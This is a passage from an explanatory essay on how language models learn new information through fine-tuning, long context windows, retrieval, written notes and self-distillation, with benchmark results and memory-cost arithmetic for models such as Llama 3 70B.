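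Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. Before fine-tuning, they had a language model read the documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that follow from combining them, then added this text to the training data. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the model with the documents in its prompt on the celebrity reversals, and better on many of the other tests. Training on the added sentences one at a time helped, because when the preceding text already makes a sentence easy to predict, the error is small and the model learns little from it.

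The remedy makes inferences at training time instead of when a question is asked, so it can only add conclusions that a model can draw in context. If Byrnes is right that no prompt can teach a model linear algebra, this method can't put linear algebra into the weights either. No one can write out every conclusion in advance, since 2,200 documents already form about 2.4 million pairs. The results also come from a single family of 2024 models.

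### Twenty facts, one after another

An assistant that learns on the job would encounter new facts over time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) imitated this by teaching Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty invented facts one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA module and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next.

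One of the facts is that Zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions ask for the fact itself, while others require the model to use it, for example to determine whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. If the answer to the vessel question states only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it gets credit under lenient grading but not under strict grading, which requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model can recite but not use.

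The researchers compared training data that repeated the same statement in two fixed formats with data that had 24 varied examples for each fact. The varied examples included rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in an everyday situation, and a contrast with what people normally believe. After training on a single fact, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above strict ones with repetition, but only 3 to 4 points above with varied examples. Repeating the statement for eight times as many steps did not consistently improve the model's use of it. Training on 24 differently worded prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it cut the gap between lenient and strict scores from 27.4 points to 5.4. Varied wording therefore seems to matter more than practice at drawing conclusions.

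The researchers also tried distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. In the off-policy version, the copy writes all the answers in advance. In the on-policy version, the model writes its own answers and learns from the copy's probabilities for each next token. After teaching the model the twentieth fact, the researchers asked it about the first nineteen and graded its answers strictly.

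| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

On-policy distillation beat the off-policy version, which is consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it trains on its own outputs. But ordinary training on varied examples beat both. On a second set of facts, repetition scored 2.9% and varied examples scored 36.8%.

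Varied wording might help by storing each fact more firmly. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more. They chose the kind of training data separately for the first fact and for the later ones. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after the model had been taught all eleven.

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
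| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Varied wording mainly reduced the damage done by training on the later facts. As the researchers acknowledge, this may simply be because 24 steps on one sentence change the weights more than 24 steps on different sentences. If so, a lower learning rate might provide some of the same protection, as it did for Joshi and colleagues.

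The model may have retained much of what it seemed to forget. In the runs with repetition, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact still kept 69% of the boost in log-probability that training had given it. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. This resembles the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described, although the probability of one sentence is only indirect evidence that the model could recover the fact.

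Even the best of these methods worked much less well than putting the facts in the prompt. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the model correctly answered about 46% of the questions that required using an earlier fact. With the relevant sentence back in its prompt, the same model answered 77% correctly. Training also damaged the model's general abilities, lowering its score on a small set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%. A larger model might do better, and so might one that could reason before answering, which was switched off in these tests. Most of the facts also contradicted what the model already knew, which may have made them unusually hard to learn.

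### Inferring a fact that no document states

Fine-tuning can nevertheless produce conclusions that appear nowhere in the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and Paris, which was labelled only "City 50337" in the training data. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added noise to the distances, so that the model couldn't identify Paris from a nearby city or a memorised distance.

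The model named the right city 56% of the time across five such hidden cities, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning. It could also often pick a typical local food over foods from neighbouring countries. In another task, the model was fine-tuned on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions such as *x* + 14. It could then often write the function's definition, and it could work backwards from an output to an input, although it had been trained only in the other direction.

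In-context learning did worse than fine-tuning on all five of the study's tasks and essentially failed on three. But the setup favoured fine-tuning, because the prompts held at most 200 examples, the model wasn't allowed to reason in writing before it answered, and the researchers had chosen the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do. A current reasoning model could probably identify the city from a handful of distances.

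The success with functions doesn't contradict the reversal curse, because the two experiments test different abilities. GPT-3.5 already had detailed information about Paris, including its location, country and food. Training only had to connect the label "City 50337" to that information for the model to use it when given the label. Likewise, it could already add and subtract 14. Daphne Barrington was new to the model, so it had to rely on the link that training created, which ran in only one direction.

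If this explanation is right, fine-tuning has a limit similar to the one prompts have under the selection view, because it works best when it can draw on something already in the weights. Even then it is unreliable. In one task, the data came from a mixture of two unlabeled functions. The model learned to predict the data almost perfectly but did poorly when asked which functions had produced the data.

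### New facts and hallucination

Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by whether Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in many attempts with ten different prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

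The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

where *K* is the number of known examples the model has learned, as a share of all the training examples, and *U* is the same for unknown ones. In a half-and-half mixture, accuracy is 40.6% when the model has learned every known example and no unknown ones, and 36.4% once it has learned them all. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm, but it also meant that the model didn't learn most of the new facts.

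A common explanation at the time was that training on unknown answers teaches a model to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this with invented facts. When the facts were about things with realistic names, such as a fictional city called Bergadena, the model began to make mistakes about real ones such as Milan. When the names were random codes, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Both kinds of fact should encourage guessing equally, so the main cause in this experiment seems to be interference between similar names. Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier outputs reduced the loss on old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as it did without the penalty.

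Newly learned answers can also become more likely in unrelated contexts, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports from earlier work. Similarly, later facts appeared in answers to questions about Zorvathine.

But guessing can still explain some false claims. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote training answers to contain only claims the model could already recall. When they asked the resulting model for 500 biographies, 56% of its claims were correct, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. It also declined 252 of the requests instead of 4, and made only half as many correct claims in total. Training answers evidently affect whether a model attempts an answer. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors about facts the model had previously known, while Becker and colleagues counted any false claim, so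 both explanations can be true.

### How many examples an update needs

A prompt needs to state a fact only once, but fine-tuning can take many examples. In the twenty-fact study, the best method used 24 examples per fact, and in the reversal curse experiment even 100 wordings weren't enough for the model to answer questions in the other direction. Treutlein and colleagues trained on 5,045 distances for each hidden city, whereas someone with a globe could locate a city from three exact ones. Their 5,045 distances were enough but may be far more than necessary, because they didn't look for the smallest number that would work.

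Lampinen and colleagues measured the difference more directly with an invented procedure that resembles taking a derivative. It turns 64ˣ into *x*⁶⁴, for example, and has its own rules for sums and products. With only a few examples, the model generally did better when it saw them in the prompt than when it trained on them. More examples hardly changed its accuracy in context but kept improving its accuracy after fine-tuning. So a single correction from an employee probably works best in the prompt, but a company with thousands of past claims may get more from them by fine-tuning the model.

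A likely reason for the difference is that ordinary pretraining rewards a network for using earlier text but not for responding well to updates, so it doesn't train the network to apply an update on one sentence to related questions. MAML does train networks to respond well to updates, by making gradient steps part of the inner loop. The number of examples an update needs may therefore result from how developers train models now, and other training might reduce it.

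The count also overstates the user's work, because the user has to state a fact only once if a model can write the other versions. In the twenty-fact study, Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model than the one being trained, wrote them. The remaining work is then mostly computation, and the fact no longer takes up space in every prompt. But this works only for knowledge that somebody has already put into words, which excludes much of what Patel's editors learned.

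## What a context window and written notes retain, and what they cost

A model can use a sentence in its prompt after reading it once, but the sentence takes up memory for as long as the model might need it. Whether context can replace training therefore depends on how much text a model can hold in a reasonable amount of memory, and how well it uses long text.

### Memory per token

With standard attention, the memory that the KV cache needs is

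bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value, and the head size is how many numbers each of them contains. Llama 3 70B, the open model that Patel used for his estimate, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and each number takes 2 bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 328 gigabytes for a million tokens. Each user's text needs its own cache, so ten people with full windows would need about 3.3 terabytes.

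Older designs needed far more memory per token. In GPT-3, all 96 heads in each layer had their own keys and values, so each token would take 4.7 megabytes of cache at 2 bytes per number. Llama 3 70B computes queries in 64 heads, but each group of eight heads shares one set of keys and values, which reduces the cache to an eighth of what separate sets would need. Storing each number in one byte would halve the remaining cache. These changes reduce the memory needed for a given window, but the cache still grows by the same amount with every token.

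### The cost of comparing every token with every other

As a text gets longer, computation grows faster than memory. Each token's query is compared with its own key and every earlier one, so the thousandth token needs a thousand comparisons. A text of *n* tokens therefore takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head, and doubling its length roughly quadruples them. This fourfold increase applies only to the attention step, while the cache and the work of the feed-forward networks double. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, applies the fourfold rule too broadly, to the resources a model needs in general.

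Llama 3 70B uses about 140 billion operations to pass each token through its weights, however long the text is. Attention adds about 2.6 million operations for every token in the context (four for each of 128 numbers in 64 heads and 80 layers). The two amounts are equal at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, attention takes almost 19 times as many operations as the pass through the weights.

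Sparse attention reduces the computing that long contexts require by letting each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. In the simplest version, a token attends to only the last few thousand, so the software can delete older keys and values. Information from further back then survives only if the representations of intermediate tokens carry it forward. Other versions keep the whole cache and select the entries that look most relevant, which saves computing but not memory and can miss relevant entries.

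Linear attention saves both by keeping only a running total, which stays the same size however long the text gets. In the regression example, a layer compared the query 3 with the inputs 1 and 2, but it could have computed the same answer from the total 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a head size of 128, the total is a table of 16,384 numbers, as many as an ordinary head stores for 64 tokens.

But the items in the total can get mixed up. Suppose each key has two entries, and a layer stores the taxi limit of 40 euros under the key (1, 0) and a dinner limit of 60 under (0, 1). The total is (40, 60), and the query (1, 0) returns 40. If the layer then adds a hotel limit of 100 under the key (0.6, 0.8), the total becomes (100, 140), and the taxi query returns 100 instead of 40. Standard attention keeps the three keys separate and can put nearly all the weight on the best match. Newer linear designs reduce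 the mixing by correcting the total as they add to it or by letting old items fade, but a table of fixed size can't keep an unlimited number of items apart.

Hybrid models use standard attention in a few layers and a kind that needs less memory and computation in the rest. If one layer in four of a model like Llama 3 70B kept standard attention, a million tokens would need about 82 gigabytes of memory, plus a little for the other layers. Total computation would be lower but would still grow with the square of the context length, and exact recall of distant text would depend on the quarter of the layers that kept standard attention.

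### How much work fits in a window

People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so eight hours of continuous speech is 72,000 words, or about 96,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. A window of a million tokens would hold about ten working days of speech. Six months of work, or 125 working days, would take about 12 million tokens, and the cache for them in Llama 3 70B would take 3.9 terabytes.

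This estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. It overstates the number of words, since hardly anyone talks or listens for eight hours without a break, but it omits what a worker takes in besides speech. An editor also watches the footage and sees which clips an audience likes, and most people read faster than they speak. A model's own reasoning and the output of its tools also fill its window, so a coding agent that opens a few large files can use as many tokens in minutes as a day of speech would.

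Written notes take up much less space than a transcript. If an assistant keeps half of a million-token window free for its current task and adds 10,000 tokens of notes a day, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, filling it takes 500 working days, or about two years. The length of the window may therefore matter less than how much the assistant can condense a day's experience without losing anything important.

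Price is another reason to keep prompts short. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model's context window as a million tokens. At that price, filling the window for each of 100 questions would cost $1,000 a day, while using 2,000 tokens of well-chosen text per question would cost $2. The gap could be smaller because OpenAI charges separate rates when it can reuse a stored cache.

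### Advertised and usable length

A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them all well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied its position. Models did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, and noticeably worse when it was in the middle.

For some time, the usual test of long contexts was to hide one sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text (the "haystack") and ask about it. Models soon got nearly perfect scores, but the question often shared words with the needle, so an attention head could find the needle by matching tokens. *NOLIMA* (2025), a benchmark by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removes most of that overlap. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum.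 To find the needle, the model has to use its knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki.

GPT-4o scored 99.3% on these questions with short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Modarressi and colleagues counted a length as usable if the model kept at least 85% of its short-text score. By that standard, GPT-4o's usable length was about 8,000 tokens, compared with an advertised window of 128,000. Most of the other models declined faster.

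Part of this decline comes from how models represent a token's position. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts this representation to suit the question. This raised a 7-billion-weight model's score on the same benchmark from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model could therefore have made better use of the text it had, but even with the change, its score fell by almost half between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens.

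Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally hard while the surrounding text grew longer. In one test, the models had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. The researchers also inserted similar sentences, such as a professor's advice to write every day. Even one of these distractors lowered accuracy, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they found that the answer's position in the text had no notable effect in their basic test.

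A more realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each history averaged about 113,000 tokens, of which only about 300 were relevant. All the models did clearly better when given only the relevant part. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, and wrongly answered that the history didn't give the dates. The researchers work at Chroma, which develops retrieval software and so benefits if long prompts work badly. But they published their code, and their results fit NoLiMa's. They didn't explain why performance declines.

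Those models are all old now, and the newest ones do much better on at least one hard search test, MRCR. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a specified one, such as the third poem about the same subject. The table gives scores on the test's second version at or near a million tokens, mostly with eight similar requests.

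| Model | MRCR score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% | R&D World |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% | allthings.how |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The developers measured most of these scores themselves, and R&D World points out that changes to the test make some of the early 2026 figures hard to compare. The two OpenAI scores cover texts between 512,000 and a million tokens. Astra got everything right between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts.

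But the newer Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as Opus 4.6 on this test, even though it was better at programming, according to allthings.how, a technology site that summarises Anthropic's own report. A company that kept its assistant's experience in a very long prompt could therefore lose some of it by switching to a newer model.

### Finding one sentence and combining many

In MRCR, the model needs to find only one passage. But an employer might ask which department's travel spending rose fastest over the year, which depends on hundreds of expense claims. If a model has a 1% chance of overlooking each relevant claim, independently of the others, it has only a 37% chance of catching all of them in a set of one hundred.

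*CorpusQA* (2026) tests questions that require information from many documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% with 128,000 tokens of documents and 50.7% with a million. The other two models tested at a million tokens did much worse, and one scored 11.6%. *SCOUT* (2026), which proposes a method for understanding long texts, argues that nearly perfect needle scores wrongly suggest that developers have solved this problem. It cites earlier tests in which models failed to combine evidence from different parts of a document.

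But a larger collection also gives the model more to combine, so scores like Gemini's don't show how much of the decline is due to length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) keeps its artificial texts at 128,000 tokens and makes the tasks harder in other ways. Several leading models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on the easier versions and far worse on the harder ones. OpenAI lists only MRCR scores under long context for Astra, so Astra's 96.3% is weak evidence of how well it does this kind of work.

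An agent can avoid some of these problems by not reading everything at once. It can write a short program to add up the travel claims, or go through the documents one at a time and keep a running list. These methods work well when the agent knows in advance what to count, but less well for a question like why a client has become unhappy, when the evidence may be a few remarks that seemed unimportant at the time.

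### Interference between tasks in one prompt

Text in the prompt can also affect unrelated tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses a prompt that contains several regression tasks in a row, each with its own examples. The analysis uses linear attention in which tokens attend only to earlier ones.

Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = 2*x* in the first task and *y* = 4*x* in the second, and both tasks have the same large number of examples, drawn from the same range of inputs. The layer can't detect where one task ends and the next begins, so it combines all the examples so far. The coefficient it has effectively learned is 2 after the first task and 3, the average, after the second. For *x* = 3, it now outputs 9 under the second rule, where the correct answer is 12. It also outputs 9 under the first rule, where it would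 have correctly output 6 before the second task.

With many examples and standardised inputs, the average squared error on task *t* comes to

‖(*w*₁ + … + *w*ₜ)/*t* − *w*ₜ‖²

where each *w* holds the coefficients of one task. The error is zero when all the tasks are the same and grows as the current one differs more from the average. More examples per task reduce random error but don't reduce this part, because they give a more accurate estimate of the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also write that later tasks make a model forget an earlier one more when they are similar to it. Their formula doesn't seem to support this, since two identical tasks produce essentially no forgetting when there are many examples.

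To see whether a real language model behaves similarly, they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, a prompt containing film reviews labelled as positive or negative, followed by news stories labelled by topic.

| Examples per task | News topics, news examples only | News topics, after reviews | Reviews, review examples only | Reviews, after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 58.0% | 93.4% | 47.2% |
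| 5 | 71.6% | 67.0% | 94.8% | 49.6% |
| 19 | 66.8% | 68.4% | 92.2% | 53.6% |

With 19 examples per task, the reviews no longer interfered with the news task. But the news examples reduced accuracy on reviews to about chance, even though the labelled reviews were still in the prompt.

Li and colleagues call this forgetting, but unlike the forgetting that fine-tuning causes, it leaves the examples in the window, and deleting the news stories would presumably restore the original accuracy. Part of the loss may also be confusion about which task the last question belongs to, since a model that has just labelled several news stories might label a film review "sports". A clear instruction could prevent that. The exact formula applies only to linear attention, because standard attention can give more weight to the examples that resemble the question. A practical precaution is to give each task its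 own window and pass on only the results.

### Searching for what to read

Retrieval is meant to put only the useful text into the window. The software cuts the stored documents into passages, typically of a few hundred tokens or fewer, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It converts the question in the same way and adds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's to the prompt. The stored collection can be far larger than any window. In a test with collections of up to 100 million tokens, *UNREAL* (2026) uses passages of 141 tokens on average.

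The comparison in *Context Rot* shows how much good selection could achieve, since the models were highly accurate with only the relevant 300 tokens. But people who knew the question and the answer had picked out those tokens by hand. An ordinary search lacks these advantages and, like a model reading a long text, can miss a mention of the Kiasma museum when someone asks about Helsinki.

As its title suggests, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which makes models cite the sentences that support their answers, holds that the main difficulty with long contexts is finding the evidence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) holds that length itself does harm. Both can be right for different tasks and models, and both give a reason to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt.

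Newer systems let the model search several times. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes methods in which the model rewrites its query, reads the results, and decides whether to search again. An assistant that finds nothing under "cab" can try "taxi". Repeated searching doesn't help when the model has no reason to suspect that a relevant note exists. For example, an employee might ask for help with a dinner invitation when a note from last spring records that the guest is a public official who may not accept gifts. The assistant will find that note only if it thinks to check.

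The short memory files loaded into every session can help here, because the model sees them even if it doesn't search for them. But they use tokens every time, so they have room for only a few such warnings.

Someone also has to decide what goes into these files and how the search works. Amodei suggested that longer contexts might provide much of what people want from continual learning. *In-context learning presupposes context engineering*, a short online note, replies that this only moves the learning from the weights to the system that fills the window. That seems right, but it is a weak objection if the model can maintain the system itself. If engineers have to adjust the search rules and prune the notes every week, they are doing much of the learning for the model.

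### Compaction and context collapse

Compaction lets a model keep working when a task outgrows the window, but it has other uses. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports that Anthropic introduced an automatic version partly to keep performance from declining as the context fills up. Fewer tokens also mean a smaller cache and less computation.

A summary has to leave things out, and the model writes it before it knows what it will need. The summary usually keeps the goal and the current state of the work, but is more likely to drop the reason for a change, as in Patel's sessions with Claude Code. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. The losses also add up. If each summary kept a random 90% of the details in the one before, about 35% would remain after ten rounds.

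OpenAI added an experimental feature for Astra to Codex, its coding tool. The feature lets the model keep notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything. The model can also search earlier windows, for example to find a test result missing from its notes. Omitted details are therefore no longer lost permanently, but the model still has to identify when it needs them. The way software manages context can greatly affect results, as it did in Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3.

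Notes can degrade much faster than in the 90% example. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model rewrites its notes in full after each task. The tasks came from AppWorld and involved writing code to operate everyday applications such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved without any notes.

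Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens, but the cause seems general. A model that has to reproduce 18,000 tokens to add one lesson can easily shorten the rest, and the next rewrite starts from the shortened version. Even before the collapse, the notes had raised accuracy by only 3 points.

Automatic methods for improving prompts tend to settle on short, general instructions, a tendency called brevity bias. In earlier work on software testing, such methods kept producing advice like creating unit tests to check that code behaves as expected, which a capable model would do without being told. Useful notes would contain details the model couldn't guess, such as which function returns dates in an unusual format.

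Their own method, ACE, adds separate entries to the notes instead of rewriting them as a whole. The model attempts a task, and a second copy reviews the attempt and extracts lessons. A third copy turns these into entries, each with an identifier and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. Ordinary software adds the entries to the list and removes near-duplicates. A mistake in one entry therefore can't erase the others.

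On AppWorld, the same model averaged 42.4% without notes and 46.0% with its context window filled with worked examples. ACE's notes raised the 42.4% average by as much as 17.1 points, even when the model's only feedback was whether its code ran properly. With these notes, an open model roughly matched the system then leading the public leaderboard, which used GPT-4.1. On financial tasks, ACE did 8.6% better on average than competing methods.

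This supports the view that good notes often suffice. No weights changed, and the notes helped the model much more than the raw examples did. But the setting was favourable, because the tasks were similar and running code provides quick feedback. An assistant that drafts letters to clients may never find out which ones worked. ACE's list also keeps growing, and removing near-duplicates doesn't resolve contradictions. If one entry gives the taxi limit as 40 euros and a later one says 50, something still has to work out that the first is out of date.

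*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) claims that storing experience as text makes a system immune to catastrophic forgetting. That is true of the weights, but notes can clearly lose information in a similar way. With notes, though, a company can keep every old version of a file and restore it in a second, and anyone who reads the 122-token version can see what is missing.

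### Skills that are hard to write down

Even a system that never lost a note would lack knowledge that nobody had put into words. People can often do something well without being able to say how, and philosophers call this tacit knowledge. One of Patel's editors may choose a clip by considering the guest's tone, the length of a pause and what the audience has recently seen, all at once. If Patel asks her for a rule, she might say that she avoids long anecdotes. A model that follows this note would cut a long anecdote even when it is what makes the interview worth watching.

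She could add the exceptions, but there would be a great many, and she may notice them only when a case comes up. Much of her skill also consists of perceptions that she doesn't experience as rules. A model that learns the job by itself may have less trouble seeing its own reasoning, because some of it is in writing. But it has no direct access to the calculations that made one clip score higher than another, so its notes are at best a plausible account of them.

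One way around this is to save examples instead of rules. The notes could contain past transcripts, the clips the editor chose and how viewers responded. The model could then pick up a pattern that nobody has stated, as transformers do in the regression experiments. But at 2,000 tokens each, 500 examples fill a million-token window. The models de Wynter tested usually needed 50 to 100 examples to do their best on far simpler tasks, and even then they often missed the underlying rule.

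Supporters of notes can reply that the notes don't need to contain the whole skill. A doctor who takes over a ward can treat patients she has never met after reading a few pages on each, because she has the same training as the doctor who wrote them. Likewise, a model that already edits well would need only what is particular to Patel's show, and much of that may fit in a few pages. The reply is convincing for jobs where general competence comes from training and the rest is facts and preferences. It is weaker where six months of practice change how someone perceives the work, because a reader without that practice may not recognise the situations the notes describe.

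## Methods that move what was learned in context into the weights

Many researchers think of the context window as a model's short-term memory and the weights as its long-term memory, and expect a general system to need both. The model would learn a new rule from one reading of its prompt. Training would then move the rule into the weights, so the text no longer had to stay in the window. Patel's imagined assistant would learn this way, working beside someone for a week before training stored what it had learned.

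The usual comparison is with the brain. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued that people need two learning systems because one can't be both quick and stable. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, records an experience immediately. The neocortex, which holds general knowledge, changes slowly as the hippocampus replays that experience among many others. If the neocortex took in each experience immediately, it would overwrite what it already held, just as McCloskey and Cohen's network overwrote the sums it had learned.

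The comparison has limits. The hippocampus also stores memories by changing connections between cells, and it keeps them far longer than a chat session lasts, so saved notes resemble it more than a context window does. In this theory, replay protects old knowledge, so a system that only copied its context into the weights every night would lack that protection.

Dan Biderman, who led the 2024 study of forgetting with LoRA, and Jessy Lin have founded the company Engram on this view. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, they describe training a separate model for each team of customers, mostly by fine-tuning small added sets of weights on the team's documents and conversations. They would also keep notes and search. Biderman compares these to sticky notes, which people find useful even though they also return to work each day with some sense of where to look.

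The best argument for these methods is that they give the model that sense of where to look. A search helps only if the model has a reason to run it, as with the dinner guest who may not accept gifts. A model can connect two passages in its window without being asked, so Lin goes too far in thinking that such associations can form only in the weights. But a window holds far less than a company's files.

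Their figures need more caution. They say a trained model can answer in 100 tokens what a leading model would use 100,000 tokens to work out, but they give no measurements. Biderman also puts the KV cache for one Wikipedia article at about 80 gigabytes on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But at 0.33 megabytes per token, an article of 10,000 tokens needs only 3.3 gigabytes, and 80 gigabytes would hold about 244,000 tokens. When the interviewer asked which knowledge belongs in the weights and which in a database, Biderman called it an unsolved problem.

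In her talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan suggests that learning in context and learning in the weights could help each other. If a model can infer its task from context, training can target the weight update to that task. Suppose a company's Lyon office raises its taxi limit to 50 euros while the other offices keep 40. If the context identifies the office, the model can learn the new limit for Lyon alone. Otherwise, training on Lyon's claims raises its answer for every office. Chan presents this as a hypothesis her group has been testing.

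Alternating between context and weights might also overcome Byrnes's objection about layers. A model might understand matrices from its prompt but not eigenvectors, which need too many steps for one forward pass. If training moved its understanding of matrices into the weights, later passes could start from there, and the model might then understand eigenvectors. Nobody seems to have shown a language model building up a subject this way. So far, researchers have mostly transferred facts and narrow skills.

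### A model that teaches itself

Context distillation, which O'Neill and colleagues used to teach invented facts, works like this:

1. Give the model the document and a question, and record its probabilities for each token of an answer.
2. Give the same model the question alone.
3. Adjust the weights so that the second set of probabilities moves closer to the first.
4. Repeat this with many questions, because a single one would teach the model little beyond its own answer.

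The copy with the document is the teacher and the copy without it is the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) adapt this method to learning from worked examples. They give the teacher a correct answer to each training question and ask it to respond in its own way. The student writes its answers without that help. The method is on-policy because it trains the student on these answers, moving its probabilities for them towards the teacher's.

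The researchers show that this amounts to RL with a reward that nobody had to design:

reward = log *p*(answer | question, example) − log *p*(answer | question)

Suppose the example raises the probability of the correct command from 10% to 90% and lowers the probability of a wrong one from 50% to 5%. The correct command gets a reward of log 9, about 2.2, and the wrong one gets log 0.1, about −2.3. The reward is useful only if the model answers better with the example in its prompt.

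On a test of using software tools, a model with 7 billion weights was right 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time as the teacher, when it was also given an example. The perfect score is less impressive because the example was the correct answer to the same question. But the researchers read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found them all sound, so it was doing more than copying.

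The student then trained on three skills in turn: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. It kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning damaged each skill as soon as training on another began. In a separate test, the model learned from about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It gave fully correct answers to 89% of the questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, and 91% with the right article in its prompt. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it got 98% right and the fine-tuned model got 80%.

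Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. Its results depend on how well the model learns in context. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but 7 points better with one of 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up the teacher's habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when it had no text.

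A sequence of three skills is short, and Joshi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning with gentler settings did about as well on chemistry and tool use. The more basic limit is that a student can't learn from its teacher anything that the teacher fails to do with the example in its context.

### Training while the model is in use

Test-time training needs no teacher, because it trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied it to the ARC puzzles. They hid the answer to one of a puzzle's solved examples, trained the model to produce it from the others, and repeated this for each example. They also rotated and reflected the grids and swapped their colours for more training data. The model then used the resulting LoRA module to answer the puzzle's unsolved question. The method raised scores considerably, but each puzzle had its own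 module, so nothing learned from one carried over to the next.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses ordinary text instead of puzzles. The model reads a stretch of text, takes a gradient step to predict that text better, and reads on with the changed weights. Attention covers only the recent text, so the model retains anything older only through its weights. The gradient steps change only the feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers. The developers train the starting weights beforehand so that these steps help, as in MAML.

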